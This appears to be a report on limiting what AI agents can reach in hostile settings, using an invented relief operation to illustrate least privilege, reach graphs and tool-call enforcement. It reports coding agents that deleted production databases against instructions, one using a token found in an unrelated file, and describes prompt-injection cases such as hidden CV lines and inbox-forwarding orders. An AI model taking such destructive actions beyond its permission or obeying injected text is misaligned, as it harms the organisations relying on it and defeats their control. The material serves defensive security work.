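# Limiting what AI agents can reach in hostile or contested settings

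## What makes a setting hostile, and what can be limited

An AI agent is software in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses and carries out actions through tools. It might search a database, send a message or edit a file, then choose its next step based on the result. In this report, an agent's reach is everything that the agent, or someone who has taken it over, can read, change or send, directly or through other systems. Access control, a branch of computer security much older than AI agents, determines who may read, change or send what. Limiting an agent's reach means applying access control to software that chooses its actions as it runs.

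Limiting what an agent can reach is harder where opponents target the agent. They may plant text for it to read, seize the laptop it runs on, use local law against the organisation behind it, or pressure that organisation's staff. Any of these could give them some or all of what the agent can reach.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces output. To let it act, a developer describes tools to it, which are functions that read, change or send something outside the model. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the cycle into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments. The application runs code with those arguments. It then sends the output back to the model. The model either answers or asks for another call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same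 loop and states that "the model never runs anything on its own."

Limits can therefore be enforced at the middle step, where ordinary software runs the call. That software usually has to prove to another system that it has a right of access, using a credential, which is a secret or a signed token. Each credential has a scope, which defines the actions and objects it permits. The other system typically checks the credential without any information about the conversation that led to the call.

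Where a tool's code runs also affects who holds the data. Most tools run on machines that the application's owner controls, but Anthropic runs some of its own tools, including web search and a code sandbox, on its servers. When an application uses those tools, both its owner and Anthropic may hold an organisation's data.

This leaves three things to limit: the tools the agent can call, the credentials those calls use, and the data the agent can reach. They overlap but can fail separately, and an accident in April 2026 involved all three. PocketOS, a small company that sells software to the car trade, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that on 24 April the agent deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to Railway, the cloud provider. TechRadar's *It took 9 seconds*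 adds that the agent had run into a credential mismatch, searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file.

The tool in this case was the ability to call the cloud provider, the credential was a stray token, and the data was a live database and backups that could be deleted along with it. A token without delete permission would have saved the database, and backups stored elsewhere would have made the loss survivable. Futurism warns that the founder's account relies heavily on the AI's own diagnosis of what went wrong, so the explanation of why it acted deserves less trust than the report of what it did. The same limits also help against plain error, as in this case, which involved no opponent.

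Five parties take part in a deployment. The deployer is the organisation that sets up the agent and is responsible for it. Operators are the people who instruct, supervise, approve or maintain the agent. The agent may start sub-agents, which take on part of the job and sometimes hold their own credentials. The service is the database, mailbox or outside system that carries out the call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same parties, but it uses "operator" for the organisation and puts the human user at the top, as the source of legitimate authority.

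The review also explains why the map needs so many parties. The party that chooses an action, the person who asked for the task, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different, and authority can be misdirected as it passes between them. A service also has two roles at once. For example, an agent needs permission to read a mailbox, and any stranger can leave text there for the agent to find.

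### An invented relief operation

In this invented case, a relief organisation delivers supplies in a region where armed groups and a suspicious local government are both interested in who receives aid. The organisation's AI agent plans the deliveries.

| Feature of the invented case | Figure |
|---|---|
| Household records held | 40,000 |
| Districts | 8, with 5,000 records each |
| Deliveries planned per day | 200, one household per delivery |
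| Batch size | 20 deliveries |
| Local operators | 6 |
| Approvers at head office | 2 |
| Longest expected loss of connection | 72 hours |

Each batch needs 20 records, or one in 2,000, and a day's ten batches need 200, or 0.5% of the total. An agent with a credential for the whole database can therefore reach 200 times the data it needs for the day. But to keep working through the 72-hour outage, the local team needs the details of 600 deliveries before the connection drops, and those records would have to be stored on equipment in the field, the worst place for them.

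### Four kinds of hostility

In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder sort security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. All three would hurt the relief organisation. A leaked list could show an armed group where aid recipients live, an altered list could send the food to someone else, and locking staff out of the list could stop the trucks. Hostile settings differ in how an opponent can cause these harms.

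Hostile content is material that an opponent writes and the agent reads. The usual attack is prompt injection, in which the opponent puts text in that material to make the agent follow their instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate with no direct access to the system hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. In the relief case, the attack might be a plea for help that ends with a request to send the full district list to a new "coordination" address.

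Hostile custody means that an opponent holds the equipment or controls the network. For example, soldiers at a checkpoint might seize a field laptop, along with every record stored on it and every credential that still works. The local telephone company, under pressure, might monitor the organisation's traffic or cut it off. A cleverer model doesn't help here, because whoever has the disk can bypass the agent.

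In a hostile jurisdiction, the opponent has legal power over someone who can reach the data. For example, a ministry could order a hosting company in the capital to hand over the household list, and the company's engineers could comply using their normal access. The risk depends on who could obey such an order, which is determined by where the data is stored, who holds the keys and which staff live where the ministry can compel them.

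The last kind concerns operators who are coerced, deceived or disloyal. A militia threatens one of the six local operators until she opens the list, another takes a call from a man posing as head office, and a third sells addresses. In all three cases the service receives the same thing, a valid request from a valid user. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication of shared computers is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

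Agents give an insider new openings. Joint guidance by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain describes an agent with broad write access for installing software patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

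Ordinary offices face the full risk of hostile content, since any agent that reads outside email is exposed to it. In the agencies' example, a hidden prompt in a phishing email causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Ordinary offices also face deceived and disloyal staff, but their custody and jurisdiction risks are usually milder. A thief takes a laptop to resell it, and an office that receives a court order can call a lawyer and may be able to appeal. In a contested region, the opponent may want the data itself, may have physical force, and may not answer to any court that the deployer can use. The opponent may also be able to use several of the four routes at once, so a defence against only one of them may just move the attack to another.

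### Least privilege, need-to-know and the confused deputy

The standard answer to these problems is least privilege, a principle that is half a century old. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs that someone must inspect when a privilege is misused. The rule suits agents well because it doesn't require predicting which program will misbehave.

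Need-to-know is the military version, and the same paper cites it as an example of the principle. Even a trusted or senior person may see a document only if a current duty requires it. An operator in one district of the relief case may be entirely loyal and still have no reason to hold the 35,000 records from the other seven. If she does not hold them, someone who later threatens her cannot get them from her, even if the threat overcomes her loyalty.

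*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates a gap in least privilege with a story Hardy calls nearly true. A company that rented out computer time had a compiler that kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing records were lost.

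The user had no right to overwrite the billing file but did not need one, because the compiler had that right. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which it was using for a given write. This made it a confused deputy, a program that someone induces to use rights they lack themselves. Checking for that one file name would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and would acquire more. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a single object that both names a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which he did not have.

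An agent is a deputy of this sort with a further weakness. The compiler treated the file name as a file name, but a language model receives the deployer's instructions and a stranger's message as one run of text. David C argues that the model does not distinguish instructions from data and only predicts what comes next. He calls such models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed the older database attacks, though filters and training can lower the odds of a successful injection. He therefore advises deployers to assume that a successful injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. For the relief organisation, one forged message could affect 20 records or 40,000, depending on which tool the agent has.

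### Why an instruction is not an access limit

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to tell it what not to do, which changes its behaviour but leaves its access intact. An agent told to "never delete anything without approval" is still able to delete things if its credential permits it. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the surrounding software enforces permission rules, while written instructions only shape what the model tries to do.

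According to the PocketOS founder's account in the AI Incident Database, the agent's instructions forbade destructive or irreversible commands without the user's approval, but Railway's token effectively gave the agent full control. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a similar accident at the coding platform Replit, where an agent deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes, despite explicit instructions to wait for human approval.

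Two accidents are too few to show how often agents choose forbidden tools, which Uppala (2026) tried to measure in *Prompts Don't Protect*. Uppala wrote 200 tasks in which the most fitting tool was forbidden. In one, a supposed finance chief demanded an urgent refund from an agent meant only for analytics. With no guidance, three models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. With an explicit list of permitted tools and a ban on all others, the rates fell to 4% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When software outside the model hid the forbidden tools, the rate was zero for all three.

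These numbers need some discounting because the models are small or no longer new, and the main test forced them to pick a tool. In a separate run, the models could decline, and no permitted tool could satisfy the requests. With only the written list to guide it, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call 99% of the time, compared with 13% for Llama. A current model that is free to refuse might do far better than the main test's figures. The zero is mostly a consequence of the design. A model cannot select a tool it does not have, and Uppala's software checks again at the moment of the call in case the model names a hidden one, so the result would hold even for a model that failed every time. It also covers only forbidden tools, and an agent can do plenty of harm with a permitted one.

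Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, trace the problem to agents commonly merging the decision about which action to take with the decision about whether anyone has authorised it. Separating the two requires an enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call. The model's reading of the situation can still be useful there. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that context may inform an authorisation decision without granting authority. If a message contains the words "head office has approved this", that may be a reason to check with head office, but it does not count as approval.

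A rule outside the model is necessary, but it has to cover an action however the command is written. A deployer can tell Claude Code to refuse any command that begins with "git push", which sends code to a remote server, but the same push written as "git -C . push" gets past that rule. Anthropic says that rules of this type are not a security boundary around a program. It directs deployers to sandboxing, which confines the running program itself, for file and network limits that must hold whatever the command looks like.

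## Listing what the agent can reach and deciding whether to deploy it

An agent's settings list its tools, but a tool often gives access to more than its name suggests. For example, an agent that can read a mailbox can take over any account that sends password-reset links there. A deployer therefore needs to map the agent's reach before limiting it. A simple diagram, or reach graph, is enough. It has a point for each person, agent, tool, credential and data store, and an arrow wherever one gives access to another.

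### Drawing the reach graph

The deployer first lists every tool the agent can call, every credential those tools use and every data store those credentials open. The list should also include any credential in a file the agent can read, since the PocketOS agent found its token in such a file. For each item, the deployer works out what else someone holding it could reach, draws an arrow from the item to each of those things, and repeats the step for each new item until no more appear.

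A permission graph needs to show the agent separately from the people it works for. In the graph in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), user A has permission to access her own calendar but not user B's, while the agent has its own permissions so that it can act for whoever has logged in. If those permissions cover both calendars, user A may be able to reach B's by asking the agent.

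The table follows four permissions of the invented relief agent to their ends. In this layout, head office keeps the household database abroad.

| The agent holds | This opens | And leads on to |
|---|---|---|
| A database token | All 40,000 household records | Names and addresses in 8 districts |
| A mailbox login | Letters from staff and the public | The mapping account, which resets its password through this mailbox |
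| Write access to a shared folder | Tomorrow's route sheets | A second agent, which reads the sheets and texts the drivers |
| Write access to a log | A copy of every tool result | A hosting company in the capital, which keeps the log |

The log is easy to overlook. Each day's batches add 200 household records to it, so if every household gets one delivery before any gets a second, the log contains all 40,000 records after 200 days. The hosting company then has a copy of the database that nobody meant to give it.

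The diagram also needs arrows for content, including messages from strangers in the mailbox. Surapani and colleagues keep one graph of who passes authority to whom and another of where content comes from and can flow, and they compare the two at each tool call. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) shows why both matter with an example in which a user asks a messaging agent to read out a new text message. The message contains an order to have the settings agent uninstall the chat program Slack, and the messaging agent passes the order on. The messaging agent had no permission to uninstall anything, so a list of its own permissions would not have revealed the danger.

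Software can draw part of the graph. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes a tool that reads an agent program's code and lists the prompts, models, tools, memory and other agents attached to each agent. It then looks for paths by which outside text can reach an agent and end up in the arguments of that agent's call to a sensitive tool. Some connections are not in the code. For example, the relief agent's link to the mapping account is a setting at the mapping company, so someone has to look it up.

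*FAVA* (2026) turns access rules into statements about paths in a graph of data flows, such as a ban on network sending whenever secret data can reach the sending tool. A solver then checks the graph against the rules. Adding a data flow to the graph can create a violation but never clear one. A deployer who is unsure whether a flow exists should therefore include it, because a flow added by mistake may cause a false alarm, but a missing one can hide a leak.

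The last step is to mark where each kind of hostility enters the graph and follow the arrows from there.

| Kind of hostility | Where it enters | What it exposes in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile content | A message in the mailbox | 40,000 records, since the agent can look them up and send mail |
| Hostile custody | A field laptop | The 600 records stored for an outage, and all 40,000 while the token works |
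| Hostile jurisdiction | The hosting company | 200 more records each day, up to 40,000 |
| Coerced or disloyal operator | Any of the 6 local operators | Whatever the agent will look up for them, up to 40,000 |

### Errors in the inventory

The graph goes out of date as soon as someone changes a permission. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies describe a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents start to rely on it. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to be doing its job. The organisation could have spotted the error earlier by noticing that the agent's tools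 had changed since the last review, or that new agents were calling it without approval.

Pilot projects can leave permissions behind. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, interviewed the chief data and AI officer of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. According to The Vanguard USA's summary of the interview, *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026), specialists on the command's operations floor built about 33 apps in two weeks and had 24 hours to deliver a first version of each. They connected everything to the Maven Smart System, a military data platform made by Palantir. About half of the tools are still in use. These figures come from one official, but the pattern is fairly common, so an inventory should include tools that are no longer used. Such tools may still have working credentials,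 which can be identified by a lack of recent activity or an owner who has moved to another job.

Other errors show in similar ways:

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Some agents are missing from the list | The register does not match the agents running on the network |
| Several agents share one permanent key | The log has one name for calls from several machines |
| Software reuses an old "allow" decision | A call still works after staff withdraw the permission |
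| One credential covers live data and backups | The graph has arrows from one token to both |

Agents missing from the list are the hardest problem to fix at scale. Williams reports in *Pentagon staff embracing vibe coding* that Pentagon staff have built more than 100,000 agents on unclassified networks with tools that need little coding. The six agencies recommend keeping a register of approved agents, having staff regularly compare it with the live ones, and refusing access to any agent or key not on it. A relief organisation with three agents can do this by hand.

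### How harmless permissions combine

Someone who reviews even a complete list line by line can miss what the agent could do by combining the items. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines semantic privilege escalation as a series of tool calls that are each authorised but together do more than anyone meant to allow. Checking each call separately misses this. For example, the relief agent is allowed to look up a household and to email a partner charity, but by doing one after the other, it can send the household's address outside the organisation.

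When several agents work together, the steps may be divided among them, so that no single agent's permissions look dangerous. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations before deployment. Parisel places every resource on a tree, with the organisation at the top, divisions below it and single files or queues at the ends. The distance between two different resources is

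distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both, and F is a weight from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Two resources in the same office, three levels down, are at most 2/128 apart. Two that have only the top of the tree in common can be a full 1 apart.

One agent can influence another if it writes to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel draws an arrow between them when the largest distance between what one can write and what the other can read reaches a threshold. For agents that exchange messages, all of their permitted actions count. An agent's effective autonomy is everything it can do plus everything that agents further along the arrows can do. Parisel then looks for forbidden combinations, such as an agent that can influence the approval of its own requests.

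Parisel gives the example of an invented company where one agent requests the release of a financial resource and writes the evidence for the request, and another reads the evidence and decides. Their most distant resources are 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 apart, which just reaches the threshold. Both agents stay well below the limit of 0.5 for any one agent, so each would pass a separate review. The analysis flags them as a pair because the requester can steer the decision through the evidence it writes.

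The threshold can also cause the analysis to miss this problem. Suppose the relief organisation has one agent that requests extra household records and another that approves the requests, and that everything they use is in one district's branch, two levels below the top. No two resources there can be more than 2 × 1/32 = 0.0625 apart. At Parisel's example threshold, the graph would have no arrow between the two agents, so the analysis would never test the pair, even though one agent could persuade the other to release the whole district's records. Parisel acknowledges that the test covers only pairs connected by arrows that meet the threshold. A deployer with a few agents can set the threshold to zero and examine every connected pair, but with hundreds of agents that would probably produce more alarms than anyone could read.

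Some other assumptions also fit the relief case badly. The model counts reading a record and deleting it as zero distance apart because both actions concern the same resource. The sensitivity labels cover secrecy and tampering but not physical safety, which is the households' main worry. The model does not represent time, so it treats an approval that expires in an hour the same as a permanent one. It can also overstate risk, since it assumes that influence over an agent gives control of everything that agent can do. Parisel leaves measuring the precision of the warnings to future work. For now, the method is useful for choosing which pairs a person should review, but a clean result does not prove that a system is safe.

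Data can combine in the same way. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the software company Broadcom. A military AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, all properly protected. Someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the system answers with a list of weak points that no single document contained. In the relief case, fuel purchases and driver rosters might together reveal where tomorrow's convoy is going, so the graph should include a point for what the agent could work out, as well as for what it can open.

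### Estimating the loss

The six agencies advise organisations to rate an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A simple formula combines likelihood and impact:

expected loss = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₙVₙ

Each p is the probability of one scenario over a set period, such as a year, and each V is the value of everything reachable in that scenario. Counting everything is pessimistic, since an attacker may take less, but the deployer then doesn't have to guess what the attacker wants.

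For the relief agent, each household record counts as one unit of loss. In the broad design, the agent's token opens all 40,000 records. In the narrow design, each token opens only one district's 5,000 records, which cover 25 days of deliveries, and staff then replace the token. The probabilities below, like the rest of the case, are invented.

| Scenario | Probability in a year | Reachable, broad design | Reachable, narrow design |
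|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile message succeeds | 10% | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Opponent seizes a laptop | 5% | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Ministry orders the hosting company to hand over the log | 2% | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Operator gives way or sells access | 8% | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| **Expected loss** | | **10,000** | **1,950** |

The narrow design cuts the expected loss by about four fifths, to 1,950. Of that, 800 comes from the log, which still collects records from every district. Storing only record numbers there would remove the log's share of the loss in both designs.

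The laptop row assumes that the opponent uses the token before staff cancel it, and the opponent may act quickly. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the software company Elastic, in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, and published figures don't help much. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident, but that figure combines many kinds of incident. Past rates also go out of date. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned on 30 November 2026 that attackers were using AI agents to work faster and hit more organisations.

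A deployer can tell which of the two designs is safer without trusting any of the estimated probabilities. The narrow design exposes 35,000 fewer records in three of the scenarios and the same number in the remaining one. It therefore reduces the expected number of exposed records by 35,000 × (p₁ + p₂ + p₄), which is positive as long as at least one of those three probabilities is above zero.

This argument fails when each option is safer in a different scenario. Suppose the organisation could move its database to the capital, where the local network is reliable enough that laptops need no stored records. A ministry could then obtain 40,000 records with one order. If the database stays abroad, each laptop has to store 600 records for outages, and those could be seized at a checkpoint. Leaving other risks aside, moving to the capital is safer only if a laptop seizure is more than about 67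 times as likely as a ministry order (40,000 / 600 ≈ 67). If the chance of an order is 1%, the chance of a seizure would have to exceed about 67%, which is conceivable in a region full of checkpoints. The comparison also depends on how valuable each record is. The 600 records show where aid will be over the next three days, and if that makes each of them ten times as valuable to an armed group, the break-even ratio falls to about 7.

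The ranking can also fail if narrowing the access changes the probabilities. If the one-district rule annoys operators so much that they start sharing passwords, and a scenario becomes more than eight times as likely, the narrow design loses its advantage in that scenario. Splitting the work among eight agents, each with its own district, may not reduce the expected loss either. If each agent faces the same risks as the single agent did, the expected loss from messages, laptops and operators is 8 × 0.23 × 5,000 = 9,200, the same as with one agent that can reach all the records. The split still limits the loss from any single incident, unless one hostile message reaches all eight agents.

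An average can also hide the worst case. A 1% chance of losing 40,000 records and an 8% chance of losing 5,000 both give an expected loss of 400 records, but the larger loss might end the whole operation. The deployer should consider the largest reachable loss separately.

### Whether to deploy

Organisations still have to use these numbers to decide whether to deploy an agent, and official bodies differ on how cautious that decision should be. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced the six agencies' joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), still contained this advice after a September update.

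The agencies argue that an agent has many connected parts, so a fault in one can spread to the rest. They also say that security tests for agents are immature. Small changes in wording can alter the results, and an agent may behave differently when it is being tested. Until the tests improve, the agencies would put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest that organisations ask whether a simpler solution would work or whether they could drop the task. Their advice is not absolute, because the same guidance includes safeguards for high-stakes actions and recommends widening an agent's access in phases.

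Eight weeks later, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which connects agents to far more sensitive systems. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The National Security Agency, which wrote the guidance with five other organizations, belongs to the same department. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that officials want to offer agents through a common network so that units don't have to build their own. Limits could then be enforced in one place, but anyone who took over the network might reach many sensitive systems.

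The main reason defence officials give for using AI agents is speed. In TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs*, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey argues that the Army defends its network at human speed while its adversaries work at machine speed. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, says in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) that defenders need the technology because bad actors may use it whatever the policy. The gains may be large. The Transportation Command official said one tool produces in 15 seconds a summary that used to take four or five people hours, though nobody outside the command appears to have checked this.

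Speed is a good reason to use agents but usually a weak reason to give them broad access, since an agent with a narrow credential can be just as fast. Narrowing access is harder for Agent Network because its purpose is to find connections across many sources, so limiting what it reads also limits what it can find.

The safeguards officials have described publicly mostly concern what happens to an agent's output. The department promises testing and oversight, and states that commanders make every decision and that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself. Army Cyber Command, which runs separate agents, requires them to qualify for a role before a mission and keeps a human in the loop for all their work. The department's announcement of Agent Network does not describe which systems each agent can read, what credentials it uses or how the department separates the data. Such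 limits may well exist, and the military has reasons to keep them quiet. They matter because a commander's approval does not stop a leak, and a false report planted in an intelligence feed could shape the options before any commander sees them. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites a defence intelligence security official outside the programme, who said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

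Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, another of the six agencies, takes a more gradual approach to defending networks. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* explains that the centre's framework estimates how risky each action is and picks out the least risky ones to automate, which often means advising a person and leaving the system alone. Dave Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, cautions that researchers still need ways to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk. The reach graph can help with this, for example by showing that an agent with the harmless-sounding task of planning a delivery can reach 40,000 addresses.

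The relief organisation has a weaker case for deploying an agent than the Army does, because no opponent will beat it by planning deliveries faster. Household addresses are sensitive, so the agencies' advice rules out an agent that can read 40,000 of them, or even 5,000. Ordinary route-planning software might be enough. If the organisation needs an agent to replan when a road closes, the agent could work with record numbers and rough locations, and ordinary software could add the names afterwards. An armed group might still learn something from the rough locations of 20 households. The organisation cannot take back leaked information, so if it could not accept that loss, a guess that a leak is unlikely is not a good enough reason to deploy.

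## Choosing and narrowing the agent's tools

If the relief organisation does deploy an agent, the most direct way to limit its reach is to change its tools. Suppose the agent starts with a general database tool that accepts any query. Depending on the query the model writes, the tool can return one household's address or all 40,000 records. The organisation can limit such a tool at five levels.

| Level | What the limit controls | In the invented case |
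|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Whether the model sees the tool | The agent has no tool that exports or deletes records |
| Timing | Whether the agent may call it at this step | Lookups work only while a batch is open |
| Arguments | Which values the tool accepts | Only record numbers in the current batch |
| Results | How much the tool returns | One household's address and needs |
| Inheritance | What a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent that writes texts to drivers cannot look up households |

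Hiding a tool is enough when the agent never needs it. If the agent needs only part of what a tool can do, the deployer also has to limit the tool's arguments. This works only if the arguments have a clear meaning. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks can't distinguish sending a payment from closing a window. The paper describes a system, ceLLMate, that applies its rules to the web requests the clicks produce, where the action is easier to identify.

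Command lines cause a similar difficulty. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, which limits a coding agent that has four tools. Three of them read, write or edit a file at a given path, so a rule can list the permitted paths. The fourth runs any command, so CapScope needs extra code that recognises particular programs. The relief agent does not need a command line, so its deployer can avoid the problem by not giving the agent one.

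CapScope also limits what sub-agents inherit. When an agent hands over part of a job, it requests permissions for the sub-agent, so the same model chooses both the work and the access. CapScope's host software therefore sets a ceiling for the whole task before the agent has seen any project files or tool results, and sub-agents can receive only permissions within that ceiling. For limits on quantity, the enforcement point should count all the sub-agents' use towards one total. Otherwise, if the relief agent may look up 200 households a day and starts five sub-agents with the same allowance, they could look up 1,000 between them.

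### A narrower tool for the relief agent

In place of the general database tool, the organisation could give the agent a tool called `get_delivery`. It takes one household's record number and returns the address and needs, provided that the household is in the current batch. The rule might look like this:

```
when the agent calls get_delivery(household):

    batch = the open batch that the dispatch office gave this agent

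    if there is no open batch              -> refuse
    if household is not in batch           -> refuse
    if this would be more than 200 different households today,
       counting sub-agents                 -> refuse

    write the time, agent, batch and record number to the log
    return the household's address and needs, and nothing else

when the agent calls a tool that has no rule:  refuse
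```

The dispatch office has to create the batch. If the agent could create its own batches, someone who took it over could collect all 40,000 records by opening 2,000 batches. The daily limit is a second barrier in case the dispatch system fails.

With this tool, a successful hostile message exposes 20 records from one batch and at most 200 in a day, compared with 5,000 under the one-district design in the previous section. At the invented 10% chance of such an attack in a year, the expected loss falls from 500 records to 20, as long as staff notice within a day. An attacker who goes unnoticed for 25 days could still collect 5,000.

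The tool should also give the same refusal message for a real household outside the agent's batch as for an invented record number. If it answered "not in your batch" for the first and "no such record" for the second, an attacker could use it to find out which record numbers exist.

The rule covers only calls made through `get_delivery`. Anyone who seizes a laptop with a token for the whole database can bypass that tool, so the token needs its own limits.

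### How an enforcement point checks a call

When a call arrives, the enforcement point first identifies the agent and the task from the session, since a hostile message might have corrupted the model's account of either. It then looks up the rule for that tool, compares the arguments with the rule's conditions and checks anything that changes over time, such as whether the batch is still open. If the call passes, the tool runs and the enforcement point removes any fields the agent shouldn't see from the result. Otherwise, the model gets a refusal and can try something else.

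Developers can often add this check without rebuilding the agent. CapScope runs on Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents. Pi notifies extensions before it runs each tool call, and an extension can block the call and send the model a reason.

The deployer may still have to do most of the work. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of several agent frameworks, the software packages that developers use to build agents. They let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default they don't check whether anyone has authorised a particular call. If a relief organisation replaced the general tool by simply registering `get_delivery` in such a framework, the agent could still look up any household by its number.

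### Fixed lists, derived rules and step-by-step filtering

The rule for `get_delivery` belongs to a fixed allow-list, which staff write once and apply to every task. This suits the relief agent, which does the same job every day, but works less well for a general assistant. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent needs to send email if its user asks it to email Alice an update, but not if the user wants a summary of unread messages. A fixed list that covers both tasks has to allow sending, so a hostile message among the unread ones could get the agent to send email.

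Progent instead derives rules from each request. In one example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. A language model writes the first rules, which permit only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules that also permit reading mail and posting to Slack. After the agent finds the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

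The agent can't obey that instruction without a broader set of rules. Progent compares each proposed set with the previous one using a solver, a program that tests logical statements. The new rules take effect at once if they permit nothing that the old ones blocked. Otherwise, an approver has to agree. The deployer can make the approver a person, or have the software reject or accept every expansion automatically, though accepting them all would remove the protection. A deployer should also treat a swap as an expansion, because rules that drop one household and add another permit a lookup that the old rules blocked, even though the set hasn't grown.

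Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks of attacks on agents. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as useful on both. On AgentDojo, 6% of rule updates needed approval. At that rate, if each of the relief agent's ten daily batches led to 20 updates, head office would have 12 to approve each day. The real rate could be quite different, since AgentDojo doesn't include delivery planning.

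Progent checks only tool calls, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes, so it does not stop attacks that alter the text an agent produces. A hostile message could still make the relief agent tell an operator that a dangerous road is safe.

Sharma and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, tie permission even more closely to the request. OAuth, a standard that web services use to grant software limited access, can let an agent transfer money but can't limit it to transferring $100 to Bob. Sharma and Jiang argue that defining narrower OAuth permissions cannot solve this, because there are too many possible values and some depend on the results of earlier calls. Under their system, PAuth, submitting a task authorises exactly the operations needed to carry it out faithfully. A request to plan batch 7 would authorise lookups for its 20 households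 and no others, even if an attacker took over the agent, and the user wouldn't have to approve each one. Their benchmark has 100 ordinary tasks and 634 adversarial calls across five groups of services.

Another system, MiniScope, works with the scopes that services already offer. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it ranks OAuth scopes by which ones contain others, then chooses among the remaining options by minimising a cost. The cost matters when neither of two suitable scopes contains the other. For example, one scope might open every field for a single district, while another opens only the addresses for all eight. The relief agent could use either to find an address in that district, so which one counts as least privilege depends on the weights in the cost formula. The MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the lowest-cost choice is unique.

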